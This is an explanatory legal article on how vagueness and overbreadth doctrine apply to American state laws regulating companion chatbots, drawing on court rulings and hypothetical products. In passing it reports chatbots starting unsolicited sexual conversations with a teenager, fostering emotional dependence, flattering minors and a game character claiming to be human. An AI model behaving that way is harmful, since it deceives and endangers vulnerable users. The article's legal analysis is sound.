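# Vagueness and overbreadth in legal definitions of AI behaviour

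## How statutes define what an AI system does

Vagueness and overbreadth are two constitutional faults that can lead an American court to strike down a law. A vague law does not tell ordinary people what it forbids, or leaves enforcers free to decide, and so violates the guarantee of due process. An overbroad law forbids a substantial amount of protected speech relative to what it may legitimately forbid. Judges developed both doctrines in cases about human conduct, such as loitering and picketing. Since 2025, American states have been passing laws about the conduct of chatbots, and the drafters have had to describe behaviours such as acting as a companion, giving emotional support, fostering dependence and passing as human. Those descriptions determine which products a law covers and what companies must change, and a judge will examine them if a company sues.

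### Where the laws came from

The laws followed a series of deaths. According to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026), a Colorado girl named Juliana began talking to chatbots at 13 and died by suicide in November 2023. Police found that bots on Character.AI, a service where users create and talk to AI characters, had started sexual conversations she had not invited. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, told Colorado's lawmakers what had happened. Sewell Setzer III, 14, died by suicide in 2024 after a long relationship with a Character.AI bot. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Raine's family is suing OpenAI. Character.AI settled with the Montoya and Setzer families in January 2026.

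Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) reports that the national association of state attorneys general sent technology companies two warning letters in 2025, and that in January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Private suits multiplied too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 13 in March, and NPR found at least 75 in September, though the two may have counted differently.

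The Forum, a non-profit that follows privacy and AI law, observed that the bills repeat complaints made in the lawsuits, above all that human-like design creates emotional dependency. Wording that works in a complaint may make a poor rule, because a complaint describes what one product did to one person after it happened, while a statute has to describe the same thing in advance for every product on the market.

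New York and California passed the first companion chatbot laws in 2025. California's governor approved that state's law, SB 243, on 13 October (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). By March 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and three federal proposals, with Democrats behind 53 per cent of the bills and Republicans behind 46 per cent. By November the Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed nearly 126 bills in 37 states.

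Far fewer became law, and counts vary with their date and the laws they include. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, named 11 states with chatbot laws as of June 2026, with Hawaii's bill awaiting the governor's signature. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted 12 in September, including Hawaii. Gluck and Fryc (2026), who keep the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states before the autumn because they include narrower statutes in Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. California and New York then each added a stricter law for children, in September and October. Nine of the 12 states that Tobey and colleagues compare have laws that take effect only in 2027, so there is little enforcement to learn from yet. Congress has passed nothing on the subject, although the House has approved the KIDS Act, a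 package that would set rules for chatbots.

### The parts of a statute

New York's October law, as published by the New York State Senate, has sections headed definitions, prohibition, enforcement, rulemaking, determination of covered minor, and applicability. Other chatbot statutes use different headings, but a reader can break down nearly all of them in the same way.

The coverage definition determines which products or companies a law applies to. California's SB 243, for example, applies to chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It places the duties on the operator, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes as whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. SB 243's definition is capability-based because it covers a system for what it can do. A behaviour-based definition covers a system for what it does in use, such as remembering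 earlier conversations and asking personal questions unprompted. An intent-based definition covers a system for what its maker designs or markets it to do. *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the bills of early 2026 into eleven types: five for chatbots in general, three for companion chatbots and three for mental health chatbots.

Specialists do not always classify the statutes the same way. Tobey and colleagues, lawyers at DLA Piper, put Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska in the group with the broadest coverage, where a bot is covered if it simulates human conversation. Eichen and Leong, of the law firm ZwillGen, include the same states except Connecticut.

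The conduct clause sets out what a covered company must or must not do. Some clauses require specific acts. All 12 laws in Tobey and colleagues' comparison require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Other clauses require "reasonable measures" against a type of output, such as sexual content for minors. New York's October law goes further and prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, including flattery and suggestions that the chatbot has emotions. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broadly worded or undefined, which in Gluck's view leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

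Scienter is the state of mind that a law requires for a violation. In chatbot laws it mostly concerns the user's age. In most of the 12 states, a company's duties towards minors begin when it knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. The exact wording is disputed. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes a Hawaii bill, as it stood in March 2026, that required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor. Safety advocates called such wording a loophole for companies that have good reason to suspect a user is a minor but choose not to ask. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected that the bill could force companies into intrusive age checks.

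Carve-outs are express exclusions from the coverage definition. SB 243 excludes bots "used only for customer service" or for a business's own operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*. Because of the word "only", a support bot that also answers general questions may still be covered, and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that many bills do not use a system's primary purpose to decide coverage. Carve-outs also attract lobbying. Of six similar bills that Transformer examined, five exempted chatbots housed inside another service, which could have let off Meta and Google.

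Enforcement provisions determine who may sue and for what. In some states only the attorney general may sue. Others, including California and Oregon, also let individuals sue the company directly (a private right of action). Oregon sets damages at $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), so an operator that committed one violation against each of 10,000 users would owe $10 million. Under New York's October law, the attorney general can seek money, the shutdown of the chatbot and the destruction of data. The heavier the penalty, the more a company will want to know exactly what counts as a violation.

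A statute can use a term for AI behaviour in its coverage definition, its conduct clause or its scienter (mental state) element, and the term has a different effect in each. For example, a legislature concerned about bots that "foster emotional dependence" could apply its law only to systems capable of fostering dependence, and require those systems to carry a warning. A company unsure what the phrase meant would not know whether the law applied to it, but if it decided that the law did, it would know it had to show the warning. If the legislature instead covered every chatbot and prohibited fostering dependence, the company would face the same doubt about every conversation its product had. The legislature could also prohibit offering a chatbot with intent to foster dependence. An enforcer would then have to prove that intent, and a company whose chatbot fostered dependence unintentionally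 would have a defence.

All of these patterns exist in enacted law. "Social needs" appears in SB 243's coverage definition, and "flattery" in New York's conduct clause. MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* summarises New Hampshire's HB 143 as forbidding communication with a child with the intent to encourage, solicit or recommend acts such as self-harm or drug use, so its behaviour words describe what the speaker must intend. It is not obvious whose intent counts when a model composed the message. Connecticut mixes the patterns. According to Tobey and colleagues, it forbids offering a companion bot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. This conduct clause depends on the bot's capability and uses foreseeability in place of knowledge.

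### What a developer controls

A company can shape its chatbot's behaviour through training, instructions, filters and product design. In training, a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers, first using huge amounts of text and then using examples or ratings of good replies. This gives the model general habits, such as how warm it sounds and how readily it agrees. Instructions are text that the company places before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and they can give the model a name, a manner and a list of subjects to avoid. Filters are separate programs that check incoming and outgoing messages and block some of them. Product design covers the rest of the product, including whether the system stores facts from earlier conversations, messages the user first or awards points for daily visits. A model usually composes its replies with some randomness, so the same question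 can get different answers. The company therefore controls how often a given type of reply appears, but can't write the replies in advance.

The same model can serve as a tutor, a customer service agent or a companion, depending on how a company sets it up. A schoolbook publisher can instruct it to teach fractions without giving the answers outright. A retailer can connect it to the order database and limit it to deliveries and refunds. A start-up can give it a long memory and instruct it to ask about the user's day. A statute that defined companion chatbots by the underlying model would cover all of these products or none. Legislatures have instead regulated the operator, and Eichen and Leong stress that the operator is responsible for the chatbot regardless of who built the model. This puts the duty on the company that chose the instructions and design, but some of these companies have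 limited insight into the models they license, a risk that Orrick raises with its clients.

### Five products

Any definition of AI behaviour becomes easier to judge when applied to particular products. Five imaginary ones cover most of the difficulty:

- The general assistant answers questions, drafts letters and writes code, and it remembers what its user told it last month. Its maker does not market it as a companion. Some users confide in it anyway.
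- The tutoring app teaches algebra to schoolchildren. It praises effort, keeps track of each pupil's weak points and sends a reminder when a pupil has been away for a few days.
- The support agent handles returns for a retailer under the name Maya, with a cheerful personality. Now and then a customer explains that the parcel was for a husband who has just died, and Maya has to reply.
- The game character travels with the player through a fantasy story, remembers the player's choices, swears loyalty and maintains that it is a human innkeeper.
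- The AI friend is an app whose maker advertises it as one. It asks about the user's day, writes first, and tells a user who has been away that it missed them.

Legislators had the AI friend in mind, so a definition that doesn't cover it has failed. The other examples show how much else a definition covers. Under SB 243, the support agent and the game character are exempt if they stay within the limits of their carve-outs. Whether the law covers the general assistant and the tutoring app depends largely on the wording of its coverage definition. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that a definition based on conversational ability may cover general assistants and tutoring tools whose main function is not companionship. NPR found that some state laws enacted in 2026 cover too little because their exemptions exclude most of the most popular chatbots.

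### How a law comes before a court

A company that thinks a statute is unconstitutional can raise that as a defence if the state sues, or it can sue first and ask a judge to block the law. Either way, it has to choose how much of the law to attack. In an as-applied challenge, the company argues that the law is invalid as applied to it or its activity. The maker of the tutoring app might argue that New York cannot use its ban on flattery to stop a tutor from praising a pupil's algebra. If it won, tutors could go on praising pupils, but the ban would still apply to the AI friend. In a facial challenge, the company argues that the law is invalid as written, and a win can free every company from it.

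Courts make facial challenges hard to win. Under *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the challenger must generally show that no set of circumstances exists in which the law would be valid. The Supreme Court applies a lower standard when the law restricts speech, comparing the law's unconstitutional applications with its legitimate ones, but the challenger must still address the statute's whole range. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court sent back challenges to Florida and Texas social media laws because the lower courts had looked mainly at the big platforms' news feeds and not at the other services the laws might cover. A facial challenge to a chatbot law would presumably have to address products like the five above, and many more.

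Lawsuits take years, so challengers usually ask at the start for a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends the law while the case is heard. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the challenger must show that it is likely to win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order serves the public interest. In free speech cases, the likelihood of winning tends to decide whether the court grants the order, because courts treat even a short loss of speech rights as irreparable harm. The court is predicting the outcome from an early record, and an appeals court can reverse the injunction or the state can still win at trial.

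A suit over a related law shows the usual sequence, in which the challenge comes before the law takes effect. On 13 November 2026 NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, sued New York over a statute that will require mental health warnings on social media. The group's announcement, *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026), objects that the state is scripting what websites must display. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that NetChoice relied on a court's injunction against a similar Colorado measure.

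Chatbot makers have less time to adapt. New York's governor signed the ban on unsafe companion features on 28 October 2026, and LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* gives its starting date as 1 January 2027. A company that cannot tell what the twelve categories cover has 65 days to redesign its product, shut out minors altogether, as Meta and Character.AI had already done by February, or ask a judge for an injunction.

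## When a statute is void for vagueness

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid the federal government and the states to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. The Supreme Court reads this guarantee to mean that a government may not punish people under a law whose meaning they have to guess. Such a law is void for vagueness. A company can challenge a law as vague without showing that it restricts speech or that the legislature had an improper purpose.

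### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

A law is void for vagueness if it fails either of two tests. It fails the fair notice test if it does not give a person of ordinary intelligence a reasonable opportunity to understand what it prohibits. It fails the arbitrary enforcement test if it allows or encourages officials to apply it to some people and not others as they see fit.

In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), a case about demonstrators outside an Illinois high school, the Supreme Court explained why vague laws are harmful. They can trap people who meant to obey. They leave police officers, judges and juries to decide, case by case, policy questions that belong to the legislature. And when a vague law applies to speech, people avoid anything that might be forbidden, including some lawful speech.

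*Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) shows the enforcement problem. A California statute required people who loitered or wandered the streets to give the police "credible and reliable" identification on request. Officers detained or arrested Edward Lawson under it about 15 times in two years. The Court struck the statute down because it did not describe what identification would satisfy it, which left the decision to the officer. An attorney general enforcing a vague chatbot law would have similar freedom to decide, after a complaint, which replies broke it.

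Large companies with lawyers are also entitled to notice. In 2004 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, announced that a single swear word could make a broadcast indecent. It applied this policy to programmes that had already aired, including two Fox awards shows where celebrities swore. It also fined ABC and its affiliates about $1.24 million over brief nudity in a police drama. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012) the Supreme Court threw out the Commission's findings because the broadcasters could not have known of the policy before the programmes aired. It did not decide whether the indecency standard itself was vague. For chatbot companies, the case means that a regulator's guidance can supply the notice a statute lacks, but only if it is published before the conduct it condemns.

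### When courts are strict and when they are lenient

A degree of vagueness that voids one law may be acceptable in another. The usual source for this principle is *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). An Illinois village required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a shop that sold records, pipes and rolling papers, sued before the village had enforced the rule against it, and lost.

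The Court said that economic regulation faces a more lenient test, because its subject is often narrow and businesses can be expected to read the law before they act and to ask officials what it means. Courts also tolerate more imprecision where the penalties are civil, because the consequences of a mistake are less severe than in criminal cases. A scienter requirement can help as well, since someone who is liable only if they know of the wrongdoing is less likely to break the law unknowingly. The Court called a threat to constitutional rights perhaps the most important factor, and said that a law interfering with free speech should face a stricter test.

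Chatbot statutes have features that support both a lenient and a strict vagueness test. They regulate businesses, mostly through civil penalties, and New York's October law provides for rulemaking, so a company there may get its questions answered before it is sued. But these laws also govern what a product writes to its users. If a court treats that writing as protected speech, the stricter test applies, and the civil penalties will matter little.

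*Hoffman Estates* also bears on intent-based definitions. The Court thought that a shopkeeper could tell from an item's physical features whether it was "designed" for drug use. "Marketed" described the shopkeeper's own deliberate conduct, and Flipside had put its pipes near copies of *High Times* and a guide to growing marijuana, so it could hardly claim not to know that it was marketing them for drug use. The Court added that a business whose conduct a law clearly covers generally can't complain that the law would be unclear for somebody else. That rule would be an obstacle for the maker of an app advertised as an AI friend if it challenged a definition of companion chatbots as vague. The maker of a tutoring app that remembers its pupils and sends them reminders would have a stronger challenge, because it is less clear whether the definition covers its app.

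### No standard, and hard cases under a standard

Cincinnati once made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a pavement and behave "in a manner annoying to persons passing by". In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck the ordinance down, observing that conduct that annoys some people does not annoy others. The justices distinguished the ordinance from laws that set an imprecise standard people can still understand. It set no standard at all, because whether a gathering was criminal depended on who walked past.

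The ordinance in *Grayned* looks hardly more precise. Rockford prohibited noise beside a school in session that "disturbs or tends to disturb the peace or good order" of the classes. The Court upheld it, partly because people know roughly what a working school is like, so a demonstrator could judge whether the noise might interrupt lessons. Illinois courts had also read similar words to cover only actual or imminent disruption, and the justices read Rockford's ordinance the same way. A state court can therefore save a loosely worded law by reading it narrowly.

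In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court turned this contrast into a general rule. Congress had made it a crime to offer or request material in a way that "reflects the belief" that it is child pornography. An appeals court thought this vague because people could disagree about what a particular message reflected. The Court reversed because it was clear what the prosecutor had to prove, even if it would sometimes be hard to decide whether a message reflected that belief. Juries settle hard questions of fact all the time. A law is vague when it is unclear what fact must be proved. The Court gave "annoying" and "indecent" as examples from its earlier cases, and said that those laws had called for wholly subjective judgments "without statutory definitions, narrowing context, or settled legal meanings".

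Suppose a state prohibits a companion app from messaging a minor who has not opened it for 24 hours. The company could still wonder whether a weekly summary or a billing notice counts as a message, and it might lose that argument in court, but these are hard cases under a criterion it understands. If the state instead prohibited "clingy" messages, the company would have no standard to measure its messages against, because one teenager might find "I missed you" clingy while another finds it kind.

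States often argue that a vague word is constitutional if it clearly covers a few cases. *Hoffman Estates* gave them some support, because it required a business bringing a facial challenge that did not involve protected rights to show that the law was vague in every application. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015) the Court moved away from that idea. It struck down a sentencing provision about crimes that pose "a serious potential risk of physical injury", although some crimes plainly do, and said that a provision can be void for vagueness even if some conduct clearly falls within it.

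### "Addictive feed" in California's SB 976

Legislators began regulating social media before chatbots, and chatbot bills use some of the same words. Two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, show how judges treat those words. Both cases are named *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*. One, decided on 9 September 2025, concerned SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, which prohibits online services from providing an "addictive feed" to minors without a parent's consent. NetChoice argued that the phrase was pejorative and standardless.

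In response to that argument, the three judges conceded that the Act "might feasibly be vague" if the legislature had simply prohibited "addictive" algorithms, but it had defined the term. An addictive feed is a part of a service in which the service recommends, selects or prioritises media that users have generated or shared, based on information that the user provided or that is otherwise associated with the user or the user's device. The definition does not use the word "addictive" or a synonym, so a company has to check whether its ranking system uses information about the viewer, not whether its feed addicts anyone. The judges considered it a policy question for the legislature whether the label matched a scientific idea of addiction.

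NetChoice then attacked the definition itself, saying it was unclear whether the Act covered services that build a feed by listing new posts from the accounts a user follows. The judges answered that the Act exempts a feed of posts from creators whose media the user has asked to see. A service loses the exemption if it also proposes posts based on "other information associated with the user". The judges accepted that it might sometimes be hard to tell which information had produced a given feed, but they cited *Williams* and called these close cases under clear criteria.

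The judges said much the same of "significant part" and "primary purpose". The Act covers services that provide an addictive feed as a significant part of what they offer, and exempts those that operate a feed for the primary purpose of cloud storage. Both phrases are matters of degree, but the judges thought an ordinary person would understand them, and NetChoice had not explained why they were so standardless that they invited discriminatory enforcement. Finally, NetChoice complained that the Act had too many exceptions to follow, but the judges found each exception clear enough.

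The court rejected the vagueness challenge to SB 976 entirely. It did order the trial judge to block the law's rule against showing minors how many likes a post had received, because that rule restricted a particular message.

### "Materially detrimental" in the Design Code

California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. The Code applies to businesses that provide online services children under 18 are likely to use, which could include chatbots. It sets civil penalties of up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, so a negligent practice affecting 10,000 children could cost a company $25 million.

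On 12 March 2026, a different Ninth Circuit panel considered vagueness challenges to five of the Code's provisions in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*. Four restrict what a business may do with children's personal information. The first bans any use of a child's information that is "materially detrimental" to the child's health, whether physical or mental, or to the child's "well-being", if the business is aware of this or has reason to know it. The others limit profiling, collecting unnecessary information and reusing information for new purposes, except where a business can show a compelling reason why the practice is in "the best interests of children". The fifth restricts dark patterns, which are interface designs that undermine a user's choices. Among other things, it bans using them to lead children into any action that the business has reason to know is materially detrimental to them. The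 trial judge had blocked all five provisions, and the appeals court agreed that NetChoice was likely to win on vagueness.

California argued that "materially detrimental" had a plain meaning, covering practices that cause meaningful harm to a child's physical or mental state or overall health and happiness. The state gave examples, such as using a child's information to connect the child with an abuser, or to recommend tobacco, alcohol or gambling. The judges replied that these were extreme cases, and that the Code gave no guidance on the difficult cases of "sleep loss, distraction, or hurt feelings".

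A company offering an AI friend would quickly meet those middling cases. Suppose the AI remembers that a 15-year-old has quarrelled with her best friend, and uses this to message her at ten in the evening and ask how she is. She feels better, but she stays up until midnight talking. Another girl of the same age finds such a message upsetting. The company has used personal information in both conversations, and it is unclear whether the comfort, the lost sleep or the hurt feelings count under "well-being".

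The Code also referred to the well-being of "a child", in the singular. NetChoice argued, and the judges agreed, that a business would have to assess its practices against any single child whose information it used. A company that treated millions of young users identically could therefore be liable whenever one of them suffered a harm that a regulator considered material. In *Coates*, similarly, whether a gathering was criminal depended on whether it annoyed a passer-by.

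The state relied on a settled legal meaning for "best interests of children", since California's courts have long used the best interests of the child to decide custody, guardianship and delinquency cases. The appeals court accepted that the phrase is clear enough in those cases. A family judge hears evidence about one child and decides what suits that child, which is why California's courts avoid fixed rules. That evidence gives the standard its meaning in family law, but a business under the Design Code has to decide without it, and in advance, whether a practice is good for every child who might use its service.

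The singular "a child" was too narrow a reference point for one provision, and the plural "children" was too broad for others. Changing the noun would not have helped, because a company cannot know from either wording whose reaction to consider or how much harm is too much.

The definition of "dark pattern" did not save the restriction on dark patterns either. The Code borrowed its definition from California's privacy law, which describes an interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Unlike the definition in SB 976, this one did not explain the word in doubt, so a company that knew exactly what a dark pattern was would still not know which harms were material.

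"Significant part" is arguably no more exact than "materially detrimental", yet the court let only the first pass. The difference is partly in what has to be measured. A company can estimate how much of its service consists of a personalised feed, so the dispute will be about how much is significant. There is no agreed way to add up a child's well-being, so two people may disagree about what they are measuring before they get to the amount. Procedure also helps explain the results. In each case the appeals court was reviewing a trial judge's preliminary decision for abuse of discretion, which gives the judge some latitude, and it upheld what the judge had said about vagueness. The two rulings are consistent, but they do not draw an exact line between terms that are too vague and terms that are clear enough.

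### Why "reason to know" did not help

California also relied on scienter. A business broke the Code's main prohibition on using children's information only if it knew, or had reason to know, of the harm. The state said that liability would therefore not surprise a business, because it could act on the facts it had. The dark patterns restriction did not apply if the business did not know of any harm.

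The state had precedents for this, including an earlier Ninth Circuit case, *United States v. Jae Gab Kim* (2006). The crime there was possessing pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, with reasonable cause to believe that someone would use it to make illegal drugs. The court found that clear enough because guilt depended on what the defendant knew about the particular sale. A shopkeeper who sells cases of it to a stranger for cash may have reasonable cause, while one who sells an ordinary quantity to a customer with a cold does not.

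The drug case required knowledge of a fact, namely what the buyer was going to do. The Design Code required knowledge that a use of information would be materially detrimental to a child. A company could know every relevant fact, including that its evening message kept a girl up until midnight, and still not know whether that was a material detriment. In the court's view, a mental state requirement cannot cure vagueness when what the company must know is itself vague.

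Drafters of chatbot laws often use scienter to soften a broad prohibition. This works when the thing a company must know is definite. A company can understand a rule that applies when it has reason to know that a user is under 18, even if it sometimes struggles to establish the user's age. But a rule against replies that a company has reason to know will harm a user's emotional well-being would have the fault that the Ninth Circuit found in the Design Code. An intent requirement can fail in the same way, because forbidding a company to be "clingy" on purpose doesn't tell it what "clingy" means.

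### How the law's defenders read the ruling

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that filed a brief in the case, treated the decision as mostly a defeat for NetChoice. The court had lifted the injunction against the Code as a whole, and against its age estimation rule, because NetChoice had not shown how the law would work across all the businesses it covers, as overbreadth law requires. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) stressed that the judges objected to certain terms but did not hold that the provisions burdened speech. California could amend the wording and keep the limits on data use and manipulation. EPIC thought "best interests" would be especially easy to remove because it appears only in the exceptions.

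That is right about "best interests", though deleting the exceptions altogether would leave businesses with a stricter law. "Materially detrimental" is harder to remove because it is the whole test in the first restriction on data use. Without it, the legislature would have to specify which uses of children's information it wants to prohibit. The dark patterns provision would survive the deletion better, because it also prohibits using such designs to extract unnecessary information.

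EPIC added that newer design codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina do not use the phrases that failed, so NetChoice could not easily use the ruling against them. NetChoice had already asked a federal court to block South Carolina's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Youth Panic Playbook* (2026), the governor signed that law on 5 February 2026, it took effect at once, and NetChoice sued four days later. The law requires online services to use "reasonable care" to prevent harms that include "compulsive usage" and "severe emotional distress". In a motion of 9 March, NetChoice (2026) called the law's standards "amorphous" and "subjective", and argued that the immediate start date separately violated due process. It filed its reply brief on 20 April. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists "compulsive usage", "materially detrimental" and "well-being" among the terms that industry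 plaintiffs now attack as vague.

South Carolina has a better argument than California had on at least one of these terms, "severe emotional distress". Courts have dealt with such distress for decades in suits over outrageous conduct, so the phrase has a settled legal meaning, and "severe" excludes hurt feelings. But in those suits, as in custody cases, a court looks back at what happened to one person. A company that must prevent the distress in advance for all its young users could argue that the settled meaning doesn't carry over to that task, as NetChoice successfully argued about "best interests".

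### Ohio and the breadth of a coverage definition

NetChoice lost a later case, *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), over an Ohio law that requires social media operators to obtain a parent's consent before they contract with a child under 16. The law covers operators whose sites target children or are "reasonably anticipated to be accessed" by them, and it lists 11 factors that may help to decide whether a site qualifies, including subject matter, music, the age of models and evidence about the audience. A trial judge held the law unconstitutionally vague and blocked it entirely. On 18 June, a divided Sixth Circuit reversed and ordered judgment for the state.

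The two judges in the majority wrote separately. Judge Eric Clay concluded that NetChoice had not proved the law improperly vague, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio's Social Media Limits for Minors* (2026). The legal blog internetcases reports a narrower holding, that the law was not vague as applied to the social media operators it actually covers. Judge Alice Batchelder acknowledged that Ohio's definition probably reached a substantial number of websites, which she took to be NetChoice's main complaint. But she wrote that "a statute is not vague just because it has a wide berth" (quoted in WYSU's *Panel of federal judges upholds Ohio's age verification law on social media*, 2026).

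Her point separates vagueness from overbreadth. A law that covered every chatbot in the country would be extremely broad, but its coverage would be clear. A company with that complaint has to argue overbreadth, or say that the law restricts too much speech for some other reason. In *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* (2026), First Amendment scholar Clay Calvert called the decision an unusual setback for NetChoice and argued that it should not stand.

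Ohio's list of factors resembles the open-ended lists that worry companies, since the statute gives the factors no weights and makes their use optional. However, the operator has to estimate a fact, whether children under 16 are likely to use its site. That fact may be hard to establish in a given case, but under *Williams* that difficulty does not make a law vague.

### Texas H.B. 18 and a ground that may not carry over

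Texas's House Bill 18 uses verbs that could easily appear in a chatbot statute. It requires social media services to have a strategy to keep known minors away from content that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, substance abuse, bullying, harassment, grooming and other listed harms. A federal trial judge blocked the requirement in August 2024, two days before the law took effect, and again in February 2025 in a second suit. Both times the judge held the requirement unconstitutionally vague on its face, among other faults. The judge did not find the law's coverage definition vague. Like SB 976's definition, it describes what a product does, covering services on which users interact socially, make profiles and post content.

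Plaintiffs in the second suit feared that the three verbs would cover their own posts. Brandon Closson, who writes on Instagram about living with bipolar disorder, had posted a comic video of a gorilla drinking beer to illustrate his last binge before getting sober. He feared that a filter would flag it as glorifying alcohol. A student group worried about its anti-bullying posts because they mention bullying and suicide. In the other suit, a YouTube executive said that the only way to avoid the law's large penalties was to withhold from known minors everything that mentions self-harm. *Grayned* predicts that speakers will give up lawful speech in this way to stay clear of an uncertain boundary.

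On 24 July 2026 the Fifth Circuit's *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* decided both appeals without ruling on vagueness. The court, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that Closson and the other plaintiffs in the second suit lacked standing to challenge the requirement because they had not shown that platforms would probably remove their posts. The majority gave the words a fairly ordinary reading, saying that Closson's posts plainly offered helpful advice and that nothing showed platforms would treat every mention of a listed topic as promotion of it. Judge James Ho, who dissented in part, would have asked the Supreme Court of Texas what the law means. Either course could produce a narrower reading like the one that saved Rockford's noise ordinance.

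In the trade groups' suit, the court left the filtering requirement blocked on a different ground, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider", and it overrides conflicting state law. Under the Fifth Circuit's precedents, the section bars a claim if the underlying duty would necessarily require a company to monitor, alter or remove third-party content, as filtering users' posts does. Because the statute settled the matter, the court declined to reach the constitutional questions.

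A chatbot operator may not have a defence under Section 230. Other users write the posts a teenager reads on Instagram, but the operator's own system composes an AI friend's replies, so there may be no other provider of that information. The section defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, which seems to describe a company that chose the model, wrote its instructions and put the product on sale. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at the Supreme Court's argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, when he observed that artificial intelligence can generate content that goes beyond selecting or sorting what others have written.

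The Fifth Circuit's judges disagreed about what counts as a company's own speech. Judge Ho argued that a platform speaks for itself when it arranges other people's posts into a feed, so Texas could regulate the arranging. The majority answered that a platform can have First Amendment rights in its feed and still be protected by Section 230 from liability for the posts in it. Even on the majority's view, Section 230 protects a platform only for content that someone else supplied. Operators of AI models could argue that their output qualifies because the model recombines text that other people wrote, or because the user's prompt drew out the answer. Their argument would be stronger for a service like Character.AI, where users write the characters, although the model still writes the characters' lines.

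If those replies fail, challengers to a chatbot law with Texas's wording would have to rely mainly on the Constitution. They could cite the trial judge's holdings that the filtering requirement was vague, but those holdings were preliminary, the Fifth Circuit did not review them, and they do not bind other judges.

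## When a statute is overbroad

A law can be clear and still forbid too much. Suppose a state prohibited chatbots from mentioning suicide to anyone under 18. Companies would know what the law meant, so a vagueness challenge would fail. But the law would stop a tutoring app from discussing *Romeo and Juliet* and a general assistant from telling a worried teenager how to help a suicidal friend. A court could strike it down as overbroad because it would forbid these conversations as well as speech a state may legitimately forbid, such as coaching a child in methods of self-harm.

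### Overbroad, or merely broad

The constitutional doctrine of overbreadth concerns laws that restrict protected speech, but people often call a definition overbroad simply because it covers more than its policy requires. For example, a state law requiring every chatbot operator to encrypt stored conversations would cover a retailer whose chatbot answers questions about parcels, even if legislators had no concerns about such chatbots. The requirement might waste money, but it would not restrict what anyone says, and a court would uphold it if the legislature had a rational basis for it.

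Overbreadth also differs from a failure of strict scrutiny, although the two often appear in the same opinion. Courts apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws, those that apply because of the topic or message of speech. The state must then prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Courts use strict scrutiny to decide whether a particular restriction on speech is valid. They consider overbreadth afterwards, when deciding whether a law has so many invalid applications that they should strike down all of it. A ban on chatbots expressing affection to minors might fail strict scrutiny when applied to a fantasy game, but pass when applied to an app that begged a lonely 13-year-old not to log off. The game's maker would win on strict scrutiny alone, while the app's maker could win only by showing that the ban as a whole was overbroad.

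An overbreadth challenge is unusual because a litigant can win on the basis of other people's rights. The Supreme Court allows this because people who fear a broad law tend to keep quiet instead of suing, so those it silences might never challenge it. This makes overbreadth a more promising argument than vagueness for the maker of an AI friend. Under *Hoffman Estates*, a company that a law clearly covers generally cannot argue that the law is unclear for others, but it may argue that the law forbids other people's protected speech.

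### Broadrick and Moody

*Broadrick v. Oklahoma* (1973) limited this exception. Oklahoma barred its civil servants from partisan politics, and state employees who had raised money for their superior's campaign challenged the law. They hardly disputed that a state could forbid what they had done, but argued that the law would also forbid bumper stickers and campaign buttons. The Court ruled that overbreadth must be both real and substantial in relation to the law's "plainly legitimate sweep", and upheld the Oklahoma law. Anyone the state later punished over a bumper sticker could still sue. The Court called overbreadth strong medicine that judges should use only as a last resort.

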